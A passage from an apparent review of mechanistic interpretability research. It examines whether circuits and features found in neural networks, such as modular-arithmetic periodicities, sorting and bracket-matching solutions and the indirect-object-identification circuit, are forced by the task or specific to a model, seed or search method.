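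Consider 123,456,789 + 987,654,321. The last tokens, 789 and 321, add up to 1,110, so the network must output 110 and carry 1. The middle tokens and the carry make 1,111, which gives 111 and another carry. In general, each group of three digits in the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, either 0 or 1. Nobody asked the network to do modular arithmetic, but the format turns a long sum into several modular ones. The networks also used the same vectors to read numbers and to score possible answers, so this requirement acted directly on the embeddings. With both optimisers, the embeddings developed the same peaks and almost perfect scores modulo 2, 5 and 10, all of which divide 1,000.

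The single-token sums never exceeded 999, so nothing wrapped around, and the training data would have been identical under addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Neither modulus had an advantage. The peaks varied with the optimiser and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one seed produced a network that could add unseen pairs, while the other produced one that never fully learned even its training examples. Some of this variation is therefore between success and failure rather than between different solutions.

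A closer comparison used six-digit addition in both versions and changed only the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The peaks and readable remainders appeared with three digits per token, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The arithmetic was the same, but the network's task was different because its inputs and outputs are tokens.

The number base also matters. Training on sums in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none, and the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two numbers with no common factor, which lets a network split the problem into smaller ones. This explanation can't be complete, because sums in base 16 also wrap around, and networks learn periodic features for addition modulo 113, which can't be split because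 it is prime.

### Features of the activations or of the model?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more general argument about structure inherited from data. It criticises any method that looks for features in the activations of one layer at a time without considering how the rest of the network uses them. The main example is the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. According to the post, such methods are likely to find features that describe the activations well, but not the features the network computes with.

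Suppose a network processes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, independently, but in the data the points $(x, y)$ always lie on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for structure the network learned. The period-10 peaks in the LSTM are probably an example of this, since token frequencies alone can produce them.

In another example, a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four entries will tend to learn "red square", "blue square", "red circle" and "blue circle", because then only one entry is active at a time instead of two. In a third example, ten neurons jointly approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products. We can identify the direction that matters from the next layer's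 weights, but not from the activations.

Several commenters thought that the criticisms were sound but the title too strong. One suggested changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as expected, which would expose structure that the network ignores. Another argued that sparse autoencoders are valuable mainly because they provide concepts that people can read, so a dictionary with "red square" in it is useful even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The authors answered that the raw neurons also contain all the right information in some form, and that finding the right form is the whole job. They said that anyone who has to look at later computations to find it has conceded their point. They also agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which was why the title says "may be".

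The disagreement is partly about what counts as looking at activations alone. Both sides accept that we need evidence about what the network does with a feature. The authors add that even a successful intervention may not distinguish the network's own feature from a very similar direction. A commenter raised a different objection, pointing out that weights have no meaning without data. Even if we know exactly how a classifier separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe until we know what A and B are.

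By this standard, a remainder that can be read from the activations is still only a feature of them. Fu and colleagues found that a transformer trained on normal text later learned addition faster than one trained on text with randomised numbers, which is some evidence that the remainders are useful. But randomising the numbers also removed everything else the text could teach about them, so the remainders may not be the reason. The evidence is stronger for modular addition, where the network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues deleted the frequencies they had found.

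### Convergence on reality, or on the data?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. They argue that pictures and text are different views of the same world, so models that learn either kind of data well will come to represent the world in similar ways. One reason they give, which resembles the contravariance principle, is that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Another is that larger models are more likely to contain the best representation.

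Huh and colleagues' main measure is the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, though the plotted scores stayed below 0.3 out of a possible 1.

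The results on numbers suggest that some of this convergence instead comes from conventions of writing. Every language model that Fu and colleagues examined has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but these reflect the custom of writing numbers in base ten rather than a property of numbers themselves. Agreement between pictures and text is harder to explain by a custom of writing, which is why comparing different kinds of data matters so much to the hypothesis.

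In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of this evidence is an artifact of how similarity is measured. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations give positive scores even to unrelated ones when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, and larger models have more dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

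To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture and repeated the whole calculation many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with $\tau = 0.5$ therefore becomes 0.2. With this adjustment, the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall geometry fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As language ability rose, the models' representations became more alike in which inputs were close together, but not in the distances between them, even over short ranges. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on shared neighbours,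 so their central result still holds, but it supports a weaker claim than convergence on a common model of reality.

Later work has questioned the contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the measures set related standards, some stricter than others, and that the training procedure and objective determine which of these standards separately trained models reliably meet.

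None of these measures shows whether two models share a circuit. In addition modulo 7, a network that uses only frequency 1 places 0 next to 1 and 6, while one that uses only frequency 2 places it next to 3 and 4. Both networks add angles in the same way, but every number has different nearest neighbours in each. A Clock and a Pizza network with the same frequency would have the same neighbours in their embeddings but score the answers differently.

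## Which tasks leave several solutions open?

Networks trained on identical data can still do a task in different ways, even though similar training text can give different networks the same internal structure. Their solutions tend to differ when training covers only a limited range of inputs, when a network has more capacity than it needs, or when a shortcut can solve part of the task. They can also differ because the "task" is only a researcher's name for a small part of what the network learned. The clearest examples come from small artificial tasks, where researchers can write down the possible algorithms in advance.

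### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Suppose three cards start in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, moving the first card to the end gives ACB, swapping the last two gives ABC, and swapping the first two again gives BAC. A network that outputs the order after every shuffle has to distinguish all six possible orders, but it doesn't have to work through the shuffles one by one.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. They found signs of two algorithms. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles first. In the example, the first two shuffles together swap the last two cards, and the other two together move the last card to the front. Combining these results gives the effect of all four: ABC becomes ACB, then BAC. If $a_t$ is the shuffle at position $t$, layer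 $\ell$ computes

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}, \qquad h_{t,0} = a_t,$$

where writing two shuffles side by side means doing the left one first. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100.

The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Moving the first card to the end takes two swaps, so it doesn't affect the parity. The other three shuffles are single swaps, so the total is odd and the answer must be BAC, ACB or CBA. A transformer can count the odd shuffles in a few layers, however long the sequence is. It then has to combine shuffles in pairs, much as before, to find which of these orders is right.

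To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer. In some models, a probe could read the parity from the middle layers, while in others it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. They also altered the first shuffle and copied back activations from the original run. In the models where the middle layers revealed parity, copying back activations at those layers restored part of the answer but not its parity. The two tests always classified a model the same way, though other computations could in principle produce the same results.

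Changing only the order of the training data sometimes changed whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, so learning which one a GPT-2 model uses gives about 1 bit of information. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they started from pretrained weights, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also steer models towards the parity-associative algorithm by first training them to predict parity.

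The associative models generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. Past a certain length, the parity-based models still got the parity right but not the order. Both algorithms work at the training length, so the training data don't rule out either.

### Sorting with a layer to spare

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, though one layer is enough for this task. All the networks learned to do this perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list, while the rest sorted almost none. Only the networks that relied on both layers, the "two-stage" ones, could also sort longer lists.

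With numbers up to 128, 26 of 100 seeds produced a two-stage network. Learning that a network is two-stage therefore gives 1.9 bits of information, and learning that it is single-stage gives 0.4. A slight increase in the scale of the initial weights eliminated this variation between seeds. Raising the scale from 0.01 to 0.013 in the second layer made every network two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer made none two-stage.

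At each step, the network has to find the next larger number in the list. In a single-stage network, attention falls mostly on the right number but partly on slightly larger ones, and later parts of the network probably choose among these candidates. This becomes harder when the numbers are close together. If a list contains $K$ of the numbers from 1 to $N$, the expected share of gaps equal to 1 is

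$$\frac{K(K-1)/N}{K-1} = \frac{K}{N}.$$

Gaps of 1 make up one gap in eight for 16 numbers out of 128, half for 64, and all of them for 128. Single-stage networks can't sort even a short list of consecutive numbers. Since most training lists contain at least one gap of 1, the difficulty probably comes from long runs of closely spaced numbers, which are rare in lists of the training length.

In a two-stage network, the first layer seems to set a rough upper limit, and the second layer finds the next number between the current one and that limit. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer also chose a larger number, but only up to a point. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

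Task difficulty affected which solution the networks learned. Nearly all were single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. Wider networks were more often single-stage. The random seed mattered most in intermediate cases, where one layer was only just enough, so the choice did not narrow steadily as the task got harder.

It would be easy to conclude that the more elaborate solution is the more general one, but the same researchers found the reverse when the task was to find the smallest number in a list. There, two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. To give the minimum more attention than $n$ copies of the next smallest number, a network needs

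$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad\text{or}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two numbers' attention scores. The second layer may help with this. Both solutions have weaknesses that training seldom exposes, and which one generalises depends on which of the rare inputs become common.

### Balanced brackets

In a balanced string such as "[()]", every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. The textbook method adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives. In 2020, Ebrahimi and colleagues reported attention heads that seemed to work this way, attending to the last unmatched bracket.

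In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but few had stack-like attention. The researchers measured how much attention varied by taking the squared distance between the attention patterns of networks with different random starts. Over 40 starts, the average distance on one test string was 2.2 to 2.3, not far below the 2.85 they got for random patterns.

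They also proved what the solutions must have in common. Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Let $u$ be what a bracket contributes to the second layer's attention output. For the network to predict optimally at every length, each matched pair has to cancel out:

$$u(\text{opening}) + u(\text{closing}) = 0.$$

Each matched pair of brackets must cancel completely, because any remainder would add up over a long run of pairs and outweigh the one unmatched bracket that determines the answer. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one that gives every position the same weight, so the task does not determine the pattern. When Wen and colleagues trained networks with a first layer of this kind, the average distance fell to 0.24. As in the grid-cell dispute, the agreement came from a design choice but could have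 been mistaken for a requirement of the task.

Networks with different attention patterns may still follow the same rule, and Wen and colleagues didn't establish which rule each network followed. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) investigated this question with 270 transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. Their training strings were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify every string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings.

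The researchers then tested the networks on strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but aren't nested. Some networks rejected nearly all of these, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted nearly all of them, as a rule that only compares the counts would. A small third group classified them by the first symbol alone, though it didn't use that rule on ordinary strings. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either the nesting or the counting rule, depending on the seed and other settings.

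Some heads attended to brackets according to whether the string had closed more brackets than it had opened by that point. Networks whose heads did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when the researchers forced all attention to be uniform, networks with one kind of these heads got worse at applying the rule, and networks with another kind got better. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ablation experiment on the training distribution would have missed most of these effects.

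Pretrained language models have no single rule to find. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven of them close one to four brackets at the end of a line of code. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 attention heads favoured the right answer at least 70% of the time for only one of these four cases. Six did so for two cases, and one did so for all four. That head alone was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. The model adds up all these contributions, so unreliable parts can outweigh reliable ones. Amplifying the most reliable parts raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. Training probably kept the unreliable parts because they help often enough on ordinary code.

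### Completing a sentence with the right name

Researchers call the GPT-2 Small name task indirect object identification because the model must name the person who receives something. According to the summary in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), S-Inhibition heads ("S" for subject) in the original circuit steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for the same types of head in three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with different training data. OLMoE resembles OLMo, but sends each token through only a few of its many MLP "experts". All three scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of 500 prompts. Xu chose heads by what they attended to and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives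 the percentage-point change in how often the right name was the model's top prediction.

| Model | Before ablation | Previous-token heads | S-Inhibition heads | Name-movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | +1 | −18 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. The large drop for Pythia doesn't seem to be general damage, because removing the same previous-token heads didn't affect its accuracy on a year-comparison task. Pythia also has a second route through its S-Inhibition heads and name-movers. Removing both types together cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. In OLMoE, the S-Inhibition heads hardly affected the top prediction but accounted for most of the right name's lead over the wrong one, so the choice of measure partly determines which heads seem to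 matter.

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Removing random heads from the same layers of OLMo lowered its score by about 10 points on average, with a large spread, so the 17-point drop from removing its name-movers is not much evidence. Xu also had only one trained copy of each model and can't tell whether another seed would have given the same result. GPT-2 Small isn't in the comparison because it ranked the right name higher on only 57% of Xu's prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its long use as the standard example of this circuit.

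Other models add to the variety. *Test, then Route* (2026) found that the strongest name-mover in Gemma-3-4B accounted for only 27% of the effect, which suggests many heads contribute. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a version of Mamba, a non-transformer model, shifts the names forward by one position and does the key steps in its 39th layer.

A single model may even contain several solutions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a subnetwork that could do the name task with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

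Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally contains several largely separate mechanisms for a task. But when they removed the first subnetwork from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 93% of the second subnetwork's connections were still in place. The search for subnetworks may therefore partly assemble ones that can do the task, rather than find ones that the model uses.

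The search method can also make circuits differ. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two automated methods on six tasks and five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. If researchers used different methods on two models, the models may therefore differ less than their published circuits do.

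### One name for several tasks

These models learned to predict text in general, and researchers later singled out sentences that involve indirect object identification. Handling such sentences in an unusual way would raise a model's training loss only slightly, so training constrains this part of its behaviour only weakly. The model also may not treat all such sentences alike.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 variants of four tasks. For the name task, they changed things like the number of people or the sentence structure. They found a circuit for each variant and measured its faithfulness,

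$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit running alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit transferred to another variant if it did about as well there as that variant's own circuit.

The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. Fewer than a third of the pairs therefore transferred in both directions, although 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded. Only 3 of the 21 pairs for the name task transferred both ways, compared with all nine pairs for the task of continuing a repeated sequence.

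Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt could greatly reduce a circuit's faithfulness. In one task, the prompt listed which object was in which box and then asked about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. When a circuit for one kind of prompt works on another but the reverse fails, one mechanism could include the other, or the two could partly overlap. Either way, a claim that two models have different circuits for a task may depend on which sentences the researchers chose. Xu's prompts, for example, all came from a single template with the names in either order.

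High faithfulness doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using equal numbers of addition problems and box questions. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the scores of the circuits they had found for each task separately. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the box circuit.

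## How can one test whether a finding belongs to the task or to the model?

A network may contain a circuit because the task requires it or because of how that particular network was trained. The search method might also have found something similar in almost any network. More work on the same network can't distinguish between the first two explanations, so researchers have to look at other networks, and untrained ones are the easiest to obtain.

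### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings.

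Their remedy is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the trained network and $T_b$ is the score for the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If a trained network beats all 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy does as well, the p-value is 0.095.

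Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older Google language model, using linear probes that judged whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 20 randomised copies. Presumably random weights still keep different words apart, so a probe can detect words like "awful". When the probes had to identify parts of speech, those on the middle layers did significantly better than their counterparts in the randomised copies.

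Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described a sample of the dictionary entries, then used each description to pick out the tokens where the entry was active. In the largest model, this worked about as well with random weights as with trained ones. But in the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one token or a few.

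Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". It also can't distinguish circuits that the task requires from circuits specific to one model. Random networks can't do the task, so a circuit will pass easily whether every network that does the task has it or only this one does. The network has to be compared with others that do the task about equally well, since a weaker network may lack a circuit just because it hasn't finished learning. The same formula works with these networks in place of the random copies. A small p-value then means that the network is unusual among those that do the task. If all the networks get the same score, the p-value is 1.

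### Retraining with new seeds

The simplest way to get more solvers is to repeat the training with different seeds. Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks and finds the circuit in all of them. If a fraction $p$ of all such networks have the circuit, the chance of this result is $p^{20}$. At 95% confidence, we can rule out only the values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5%, which leaves

$$p \ge 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.861.$$

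Up to about 14% of the networks could therefore lack the circuit. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of seeds. The last column gives the maximum number of bits the finding could still reveal about which network one has, which is $\log_2(20)/n$ for $n$ seeds.

| Seeds, all with the circuit | Possible share of exceptions | Most the finding could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4.3 bits |
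| 5 | 45% | 0.86 bits |
| 20 | 14% | 0.22 bits |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.09 bits |
| 299 | 1% | 0.01 bits |

If 19 of the 20 networks have the circuit, the limit rises to about 22%. Small samples can easily mislead. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 sorting transformers in one setting, and 74 used the single-stage solution. Someone who trained only five would have about a one in five chance of seeing only that solution, and might conclude that the task allowed no other.

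The calculation assumes that the search correctly detects whether each network has the circuit. A search that reports the circuit in every network, even those that lack it, will also score 20 out of 20, so researchers should test it on networks that they know lack the circuit.

The largest seed study of language models so far is by Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 50 copies of each of their designs with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer design, which had the size of GPT-2 Small. To measure how stable a head is, they looked for its closest match in the same layer of every other copy:

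$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \max_j\, \bar s(i, j_n).$$

Here $i$ is a head in copy $m$, $j_n$ is a head in copy $n$, $N$ is the number of copies, and $\bar s$ is the average cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns over a set of prompts.

In one eight-layer design, average head stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. In later layers, the unstable heads also tended to be more important than their neighbours. The residual stream varied less than the heads. Adding weight decay made the heads considerably more stable, so how often a head recurs depends partly on the training recipe.

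These scores aren't estimates of $p$. Attention weights can't be negative, so even unrelated patterns have some similarity. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another more than heads within a middle layer do, so a close match is easier to find in those layers. As with the balanced-bracket networks, two networks with different attention patterns may still use the same algorithm.

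*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares the behaviour as well as the heads of Pythia-14M models that were trained on the same text in the same order but started from different random weights. Their ability to use context to interpret ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the most important heads were in different layers. The finding that such a model has heads for this purpose might therefore hold for every seed, even though their layer varies.

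Testing many seeds still covers only one architecture, one dataset and one training recipe, and most published models have only one seed to study. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for particular commercial or research purposes. The seed calculation assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply to a handful of published models that show the same result.

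### Changing one factor at a time

Retraining with new seeds holds everything else fixed. To find out what else a circuit depends on, researchers have to change other factors one at a time, as Fu and colleagues did with training text and tokenisation. Training large models this way is expensive, so most comparisons use existing models.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on two programming languages, Python and Rust. The study covered 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that contained only its keyword, for example in a comment. Let $A$ be the set of neurons that were active on every prompt of the first kind and $B$ the set that were active on every prompt of the second kind. The concept fraction is then

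$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|},$$

the share of $A$ that responds to the concept and not just to the word. If 400 neurons are active for every "for" loop and 300 of them are also active whenever "for" appears in a comment, the fraction is 0.25.

Largely the same concepts had high fractions in both models. The correlation between the models' rankings of concepts was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 means identical rankings. But in both languages, the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For six simple Python keywords, such as "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

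Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own circuitry, and that the model determines where and how it processes them. The programming language also mattered, since the average fraction for Rust concepts was 2.9 times that for Python concepts in Qwen and 2.1 times in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax.

"Determines" is a strong word for correlations of this size, which leave more than half of the variation in one model's ranking unexplained by the other's. The difference in location could also be partly an artefact of the activation threshold. In every layer of both models, Wilam counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, so the results depend on where each model's activations are large. Ablation gave some support to the circuits, but only for Python in Qwen. Four of the seven concepts tested there passed clearly and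 two passed narrowly. For "break", removing random neurons had a larger effect than removing the circuit.

Wilam states that two models are too few to generalise from. The two models differ in training data, architecture and initial weights, so a finding "determined by the model" could be due to any of these. By the seed calculation, a circuit found in both could be missing from up to 78% of other networks, even if the two were drawn at random.

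### Descendants of one checkpoint

Two models may also share a circuit because they descend from the same model. Developers often fine-tune, compress or merge published models, and they don't always document which ones they started from. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one model will probably all keep most of its circuits, whether or not the task requires them, so for the seed calculation they are closer to one network than to twenty. For example, two of the five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison are fine-tuned versions of two others, so the comparison has only three separate cases.

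Researchers can detect from the weights whether two models share ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether two models started from independent random weights. The tests compare the similarity between the two models with the similarity between simulated copies that would be equally likely if the models were independent. Among all 210 pairs of 21 open models, the tests identified every related pair. They also worked when one model had been heavily fine-tuned.

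Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a score to distinguish models that share ancestry from models that only behave similarly. The score perfectly distinguished a model's fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent models. It also distinguished them from distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs but don't inherit its weights. In a test on public versions of LLaMA-2, it correctly classified three related and seven unrelated checkpoints.

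Passing such a test doesn't make two models fully independent evidence about a task. A distilled model learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs, including the errors, which is a narrower task than the one the teacher learned. If the two share a circuit, the narrower task may have forced the distilled model to use it, even though the original task didn't force the teacher to.

### Differences that come from the search

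Two searches of the same network for the same behaviour can return different circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to study how five Pythia models copy from a repeated sequence. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, so the right continuation was the target. The conditions differed only in how often the words appeared in the training text. There were four frequency bands and a mixed control, and searching each model with three fresh sets of prompts per condition gave 75 circuits.

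The circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more connections on average than two from different bands, but the gap was small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They added the connections that appeared in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose:

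$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in the other conditions}}{\text{gain in the condition they came from}}.$$

If the extra connections raise accuracy by 50 points in their own condition and by an average of 45 in the others, their efficiency is 45/50, or 0.9. A specialised mechanism would score well below 1. Average efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Only 1–2% of these connections appeared consistently when the researchers repeated the search with fresh prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

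Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant copying a word from the prompt and another meant giving a memorised answer. Ablation showed that six of these networks used different parts for copying and recall, and the tests found differences in both structure and function. The result for word frequency doesn't rule out specialisation at a finer level, such as individual token positions or features within a head.

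Other differences within a model do affect performance. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits for variants of the same task often failed to transfer. Overlap also predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Testing a circuit on the other condition is therefore more informative than counting shared connections.

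This test is hard to apply to two separately trained models, because a head in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Researchers can still repeat the search several times on each model. If one model's circuits differ from each other as much as they differ from the other model's circuits, the comparison gives no evidence that the models differ.

### Similarities that come from the search

The search can also make unrelated mechanisms look alike. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy on a task fell when they removed its own circuit and when they removed the circuits for five other tasks. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's when the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, but by 29.4 points more when they consisted of individual neurons.

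The larger components, the MLPs, seem to do work that many tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and 3 heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. If two models both use their early MLPs for addition, they may share only the processing that any text requires. One way to check is to also compare the two models' circuits for an unrelated task. If their addition circuits are no more alike than their circuits for that task, we can learn little about addition from the similarity.

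Using individual neurons creates the opposite problem. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each example of a task and checked which parts recurred in at least half of the examples. The recurring parts made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit for heads and MLPs, but only 3.9% for neurons. A list of neurons is therefore more specific to the task, but it describes individual examples better than the task as a whole.

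### Several explanations of one network

Even a complete search of a tiny network may turn up more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations.

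They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". The network had perfect matches for both, 159 in total, and changing the neurons in a match had exactly the effects its algorithm predicted.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This effect resembles the contravariance principle, but it concerns how many explanations fit one network rather than how many networks solve the task.

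Two researchers could therefore study identical networks and publish different algorithms. This matters for comparing models, because to show that two networks work differently, researchers need to check whether the explanation of each one would also fit the other. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters more generally, since one might accept any explanation that helps to predict and control the network.

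### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Sun and Toneva's Congruity test compares the algorithms of two networks without choosing an explanation for either. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if the same networks can carry them out. The test generates variants of each network by changing parts outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether two variants of one network are closer to each other than to a variant of the other network. The distance depends on how well a linear map can turn one network's internal representations into another's.

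Each round includes two such comparisons, one starting from each network, and each adds 1 to a total $s$ if the variants of the same network are closer. After $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

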